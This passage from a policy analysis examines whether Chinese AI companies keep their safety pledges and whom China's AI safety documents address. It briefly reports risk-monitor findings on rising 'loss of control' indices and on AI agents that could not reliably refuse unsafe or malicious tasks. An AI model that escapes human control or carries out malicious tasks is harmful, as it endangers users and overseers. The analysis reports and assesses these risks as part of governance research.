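Models may not have become safer overall. Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitor tests models repeatedly and calculates a risk index for each of four areas. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which summarises the first results from late 2025, reports that the highest index recorded had risen over the previous year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. In May 2026 Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety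 against loss of control had stagnated. By August the indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold.

Concordia AI launched a second version of the platform in July, before the August results, so a change of method may account for part of the jump. The figures also cover frontier models in general, so they cannot show that the signatories did worse than other developers. A more capable model can raise the index even if its developer tests it as promised.

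### The Western record

Missed promises are common outside China too. The table gives the Index's overall scores, on a scale where an A+ is worth 4.3, and its grades in the four areas closest to the Chinese pledge.

| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | B- |
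| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | D- |

The three companies with failing overall grades are xAI (American), DeepSeek (Chinese) and Mistral (French). Mistral signed the Seoul Commitments but, like Z.ai, has not published a framework. In the current harms category, which includes the results of standard safety tests, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud did better than Meta and xAI.

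The Chinese companies still lag far behind the leading Western ones, especially on risk assessment, and the gap has not been closing. Since the previous edition, Z.ai's overall grade has fallen from D to D- and DeepSeek's from D to F, while Alibaba Cloud's has stayed at D-. OpenAI's and xAI's grades also fell. The grades may have changed partly because the institute added two indicators and a new expert.

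The Chinese companies stand out more on the central promise of the Seoul Commitments, which was to publish a framework. In 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* counted eight of the twenty signatories that had not published one. The eight included all three Chinese signatories and five of the other seventeen. If the eight had been picked at random from the twenty, all three Chinese companies would have been among them only about 5% of the time. The difference is noticeable, but it rests on three start-ups, two of which had signed only in February 2025.

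The law may explain part of the difference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts, counts twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025, and notes that a few jurisdictions are starting to require some of these practices. The Future of Life Institute links the fuller frameworks of five companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, to approaching deadlines under American and European law. These companies therefore have legal reasons to publish as well as a voluntary promise to keep. But the law can't explain the whole difference, since Mistral is based in the European Union.

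Western companies have also weakened some of their promises. According to the Index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all diluted or abandoned pledges to stop on their own if a model became too dangerous. Anthropic, for example, now makes a pause depend partly on what its competitors do. The 2024 Commitments contain no such pledge to stop, so counting broken promises would make the more ambitious companies look worse than those that promised little.

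Even the best-graded companies leave important tests undone. None of the nine companies graded had run trials with people to measure how much its current flagship model would help someone cause harm. Almost none had a fully independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI said outside testers finished testing its model only after a period of broad use inside the company.

A gap between what a company promises and what it does is weak evidence of a specifically Chinese motive. If such a gap proved that DeepSeek signed its commitments to impress foreigners, it would prove something similar about Mistral, whose leaders openly play down the most extreme risks.

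### What companies do when the law requires it

Chinese companies put far more effort into following the binding rules on content. According to Concordia AI, provincial and national authorities must both approve a public chatbot before its developer can register it. The Index lists the possible penalties for breaking China's binding rules on data and AI, including fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, suspension of the service, removal from app stores and, in criminal cases, prison.

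However, the Index found no binding national rule or standard in China that explicitly deals with frontier risks, the dangers that most concern foreign AI scientists. According to ChinAI's summary of an interview with Zhang Linghan, a Chinese law professor, China does not require regular red-teaming for these risks and relies mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and timely reports to the government.

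The companies' priorities seem to match the rules. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on conversations in Shanghai in July, found that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority. Regulators were concentrating on content. Several interviewees also blamed American chip restrictions, which they said left laboratories with less computing power for safety tests. That argument may be partly true, but it also helps companies that want the restrictions lifted.

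CAICT's first results for 2026 fit this pattern. It tested AI agents that run on users' own devices and found that they rarely produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The law may not be the only cause, because refusing a dangerous task may be harder than avoiding forbidden words.

Companies do not comply perfectly even on content. CAICT and Ant Group, itself a signatory, tested DeepSeek's R1 model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. They found sensitive material in 6% of the reasoning and called this a "new type of content security risk". The test also shows that companies and officials look for this kind of failure.

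### What the gap can and cannot show

Weak enforcement, borrowing and insincere signalling can all leave promises unkept. Even a company that meant what it signed may put the work off if customers want new models and nobody punishes delay. A gap between promises and practice therefore doesn't help much in choosing between these explanations, but it matters which promises the companies neglect.

If the companies had mainly wanted foreign approval, they should have kept the promises that foreigners can check most easily. Publishing a safety framework in English is one of the easiest ways to win approval from foreign specialists. Yet Z.ai apparently still had none two years after it signed in Seoul, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba answered the institute's survey. This is moderate evidence that signalling to foreign audiences was not the companies' main continuing motive. It is much weaker evidence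 about CAICT or the government, which may have wanted the pledge for diplomatic purposes even if the companies did not care.

A defender of the signalling explanation could reply that the companies expected the signature alone to be enough. The Index offers some support for this, since it gave the companies without frameworks a little credit for signing safety commitments, although one expert dismissed these as "generic and used only as a reference". A company that got even slight credit for signing would have less reason to spend money on the rest.

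The borrowing explanation fits the safety teams and CAICT's generic list of practices fairly well. But large companies set up departments for many reasons, and companies often keep public summaries brief when they fear embarrassment or want to protect their methods.

Weak enforcement best fits the contrast with the content rules, and it also helps explain why Western companies published more as legal deadlines approached. But it doesn't explain why companies signed. Weak enforcement would leave promises unkept whether CAICT had copied them from Seoul, developed them from Chinese practice or written them for foreign readers.

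## Which foreigners would be the audience, and what would China gain?

Chinese issuers may be addressing at least four groups of foreigners: AI safety institutes and the governments that host summits, the governments of developing countries, people abroad who use Chinese models, and officials in Washington. A text that appeals to one group may not interest another. A safety institute looks for test methods and thresholds, while a government with little computing power is more likely to want training and cheap access to AI.

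| Audience | What China or its companies could gain | Documents that fit best |
|---|---|---|
| Safety institutes and summit hosts | A seat at the table | CnAISDA's founding announcement; the Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework |
| Developing countries | Support for Chinese-led bodies and standards | The 2025 Action Plan; most of the texts from the 2026 World AI Conference |
| Users of Chinese models abroad | Trust, and therefore sales | The company pledges |
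| Washington | A basis for talks | Few of the documents; mainly what leaders say when they meet |

### Developing countries and the 2026 conference

On 16 July 2026, the day before the World AI Conference opened in Shanghai, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Asia Society lists Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Russia and Serbia among the reported founders and notes that no major Western democracy joined. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi called WAICO a response to "the call of the Global South" (developing countries).

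Xi also made some specific offers. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) lists 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, and access for 30 countries to a Chinese tool that warns of dangerous weather. The training offer is modest, since a hundred countries sharing it equally would each get ten places a year.

Chinese agencies released three texts on international cooperation on 17 July. One was the AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan, published by the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, and other departments. Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026) lists its eight initiatives: data, computing power, open-source software, applications, training, standards, safety governance and AI for the common good. Safety is one of the eight, and that initiative mainly proposes platforms for sharing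 good practice, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Advancing Inclusive AI Development through Global Governance* (2026). The plan does not mention WAICO, but Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026) calls it "unmistakably the new body's to-do list".

The Cyberspace Administration proposed an initiative on AI agents. Its main aim, according to CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents* (2026), is to establish common ways to identify agents and let them communicate, so that systems from different countries and companies can work together. The non-binding initiative also calls for safeguards in the design and use of agents, and for money and training for developing countries. The industry ministry and its partners issued the third text, an action plan on AI ethics, which they based on the United Nations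 agreements of 2024, according to CADE's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026).

Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, thinks China is openly recruiting friends outside the West. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Costigan points to the planning agency's promise of "global public scientific goods" for the Global South and to the agents initiative's section on respecting different models of governance. Xi also said AI should not undermine the cultural uniqueness of other nations. Costigan writes that policymakers in Washington are likely to dismiss such lines, "but they are not the target audience".

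Costigan doubts the promises will be easy to keep. China still presents itself as a developing country, a claim that gets harder to believe as its economic power grows. Taiwan is building a language model based on its own government data, minority languages and traditional characters, and Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that project in the name of cultural diversity.

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China also sees a commercial aim, describing WAICO as a bid to compete with the United States over AI governance and to steer developing countries towards China's "AI stack", meaning its models and the technology they run on. In this reading, Xi is betting that governments that cannot afford the best American models and distrust institutions they did not help to build will welcome a Shanghai-based alternative. China's earlier attempts to found technology organisations have had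 little success, and Schaefer wanted to see a broader range of countries join before taking this one seriously. By November WAICO had 38 founding members, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The nine additions would meet Schaefer's condition only if they are different kinds of countries from the first 29.

Chinese scholars describe the same policy more generously. Yao (2026), in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a report from Fudan University, argues that cooperation should build developing countries' own abilities without making them dependent on foreign technology. Schaefer writes of an opportunity to "cultivate global dependency". The two accounts differ on whether a country that has adopted Chinese models and chips can switch to others at a reasonable cost, which outsiders could eventually check. The agents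 initiative would make switching easier if countries carried it out as written, because it calls for infrastructure that does not tie users to a single company or platform.

Developing countries are very probably the main audience for the July 2026 texts, but that does not explain why Chinese institutions write about catastrophic risks. The United Nations received more than 1,500 submissions for a meeting on AI governance in Geneva that month. According to Asia Society, most non-government groups ranked safety first, while governments prioritized building countries' ability to use AI. An official who wants those governments' support has good reason to offer training and computing power, and much less reason to discuss models that escape human control.

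### Safety institutes and summit hosts

Safety institutes and summit hosts are more plausible readers for texts about extreme risks. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes CnAISDA, which launched in Paris, as a "passport" to important conversations for the party leadership. China usually prefers to discuss AI at the United Nations, but the safety institutes had formed their network elsewhere, so China needed another way to take part.

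Some institutes were also willing to work with Chinese partners. Singer and colleagues report that Britain's institute had approached Chinese organisations and that Singapore had worked with the Beijing Academy of AI on red-teaming. American institutions were less accessible, partly because the US government had put the Beijing academy on a trade blacklist.

Western governments then became less interested in safety, which allows a rough test of this motive. Yao points out that Britain and the United States renamed their safety institutes, and that the Paris summit and the 2026 summit in India focused on development, innovation and investment. If Chinese bodies had written about extreme risks mainly to please these governments, they should have written less about those risks as the governments' interest declined. Instead, TC260 added material on such risks in version 3.0 of its framework,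 and Xi gave AI safety more attention than before.

This is moderate evidence that Western institutes and summit hosts are not the main audience for the state's own documents. It would be stronger if Western interest had kept falling. But Asia Society describes how powerful new American models revived debate in the United States in mid-2026 over how to control model releases, so Chinese officials may have expected foreign interest in safety to return.

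### Users of Chinese models abroad

Xiaomeng Lu argues, partly by pointing to foreign markets, that China's progress in AI gives its leaders more reason to show that they share foreign concerns. Lu's example is a public call by more than 200 AI researchers and former heads of state for the United Nations to set binding "red lines". Lu does not claim to know whether the change is strategic or opportunistic, and notes that China still imposes only modest requirements on the models behind its chatbots.

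Companies have a direct financial interest in foreign trust. Alvin Graylin, writing for Asia Society, reports that Chinese laboratories earn little at home from text and general-assistant services, and that a growing share of their revenue comes from abroad. Ng and Chan note that Chinese open-source models appeal to users in developing countries partly because they are often cheaper than American ones.

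The company pledge is an awkward way to reassure these customers, though, because a ministry's think tank drafted it. Graylin also found that firms planning to expand often resist government shareholdings, because state ownership can count against them abroad. The pledge could remind customers of the state ties that such firms want to play down. An independent test or a delayed release, like the one Z.ai announced for GLM-5.3, would probably reassure customers more.

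Foreign users may also worry about different risks than AI scientists do. Yao gives the example of Malaysia, where a local company runs AI systems on Chinese chips and DeepSeek's models, and a national laboratory has adapted Z.ai's models in a way meant to keep control of data within the country. Users like these probably care more about the pledge's promises on data protection than about its promise to study frontier risks. It is not known whether any foreign customer has chosen a Chinese model because of the pledge.

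### Washington

Costigan's judgement concerns passages on cultural diversity and help for developing countries, so it does not rule out Washington as an audience for other statements. China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on AI after Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reported that they held the first round in September. Xi then called at the White House for AI to stay under human control, while Trump resisted new limits, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Xi had used almost the same words in Shanghai two months earlier.

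At the September meeting, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling incidents involving AI, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). They also agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that in November Trump again rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety. But the two leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

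The two sides agreed in May to hold talks, so the July documents and version 3.0 of the TC260 framework cannot have persuaded the Americans to start them. The texts could still have given negotiators on both sides official Chinese wording to refer to during the talks. Earlier documents may have helped bring about the talks, although they aren't credited in any of these news reports.

Above all, China wants the US government to take Chinese firms off its sanctions and export-control lists. Graylin heard this request more often than any other in Shanghai. A safety document is at best an indirect way to achieve that. Graylin also thinks Chinese regulators would be more receptive to proposals on stopping criminals and terrorists from misusing AI than to proposals on loss of control.

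Xi has therefore spoken about loss of control more prominently than the regulators' priorities would suggest. He may have been ahead of the bureaucracy or speaking partly to listeners abroad. His words reached some of them. According to Paul Triolo, another of Asia Society's experts, a leading AI safety researcher joked that Xi's comments on safety "could have been written by me".

### How foreign attention helps people in China

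Foreign attention can also serve domestic goals. According to Singer and colleagues, the government mainly wanted a part in global discussions, while the experts behind CnAISDA already feared the risks it was supposed to address. The experts offered the state a way to participate, and in return they got an institution that gave their concerns more standing in China.

The experts' public records support this account. Fu Ying led work on a set of AI principles in 2019, including one that AI should be safe and controllable. Xue Lan chaired the advisory body that issued ethical norms in 2021, which included keeping AI under human control at all times. Both texts came before the first AI safety summit, so neither could have been written for a summit or a safety institute. In 2023 Zeng Yi signed an international statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.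 Singer and colleagues also drew on dozens of interviews, in which participants may have described their own motives too favourably, but the public records do not depend on anyone's memory.

Sincere experts can still serve other interests. In the newspaper article that announced the network, Fu Ying argued that open-source models have a safety advantage because outsiders can find their flaws more easily. She disagreed with Yoshua Bengio, who has warned about the dangers of open-sourcing powerful models. Many leading Chinese developers release open-source models, so her argument also helped them. One of CnAISDA's founders, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has little connection with AI, and Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to represent industrial development alongside the safety experts.

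CAICT used foreign approval differently, telling Chinese readers that foreign colleagues had highly praised the companies' commitments. Its notice on the CnAISDA framework of July 2025 mentions that four Turing Award winners attended the session. But it does not name anyone who gave the praise or quote what they said, so readers cannot tell whether a Turing Award winner gave a considered opinion or someone was just being polite.

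Chinese media use foreign endorsements in a similar way. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance published in English a Chinese telecommunications newspaper's report on the 2026 conference. The report presents the industry ministry's ethics plan alongside remarks by a German parliamentary adviser and officials from Cameroon and Sri Lanka. They support global AI governance in general, but none comments on the ministry's plan in the remarks quoted. An article on the website of Fudan University's development institute has a more direct headline, *Experts praise Beijing's role in bridging global AI divide* (Fudan Development Institute, 2026).

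The three texts released on 17 July 2026 may also have had an audience inside the government. Xi was attending the conference in person for the first time, and the planning agency, the internet regulator and the industry ministry each had a part in a document that supported his diplomacy. Each agency would have wanted something to present. This is an inference from the occasion, but it could help explain why three parts of the government had overlapping international plans ready on the same day.

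These domestic uses complicate the idea that the documents are signals to foreigners. If CAICT wanted foreigners to admire the pledge so that it could report this to the ministry, it was trying to influence foreigners only as a way to influence officials at home. It would have needed a few famous guests and an account in Chinese, but not many readers abroad. CAICT arranged something close to this in Shanghai.

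### Several motives in one document

The 2025 Commitments Framework brought together officials, CAICT, CnAISDA's experts and the companies that had signed the earlier version, and they could have had different reasons for supporting it. The state could use the text in diplomacy. CAICT could gain standing with its ministry, and the experts could bring frontier risks into a document that Chinese companies might adopt. A company might have signed to satisfy officials, to reassure customers or because it already met most of the commitments.

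A motive that explains one clause may not explain another. The promise to join international discussions fits the aims of the state and CAICT. The promise to prevent misuse in "frontier fields" fits the experts' long-standing concerns, and the promises on data fit companies' need to satisfy regulators and customers. These matches are uncertain because CAICT has not published drafts that would show who asked for which words.

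The same applies to evidence about conduct. If DeepSeek publishes little about its safety tests, that may show that the company does not care much about foreign opinion, but it is not evidence of whether Andrew Yao's warnings are sincere. Even if the experts are sincere, the government might not slow down a profitable company on their advice.
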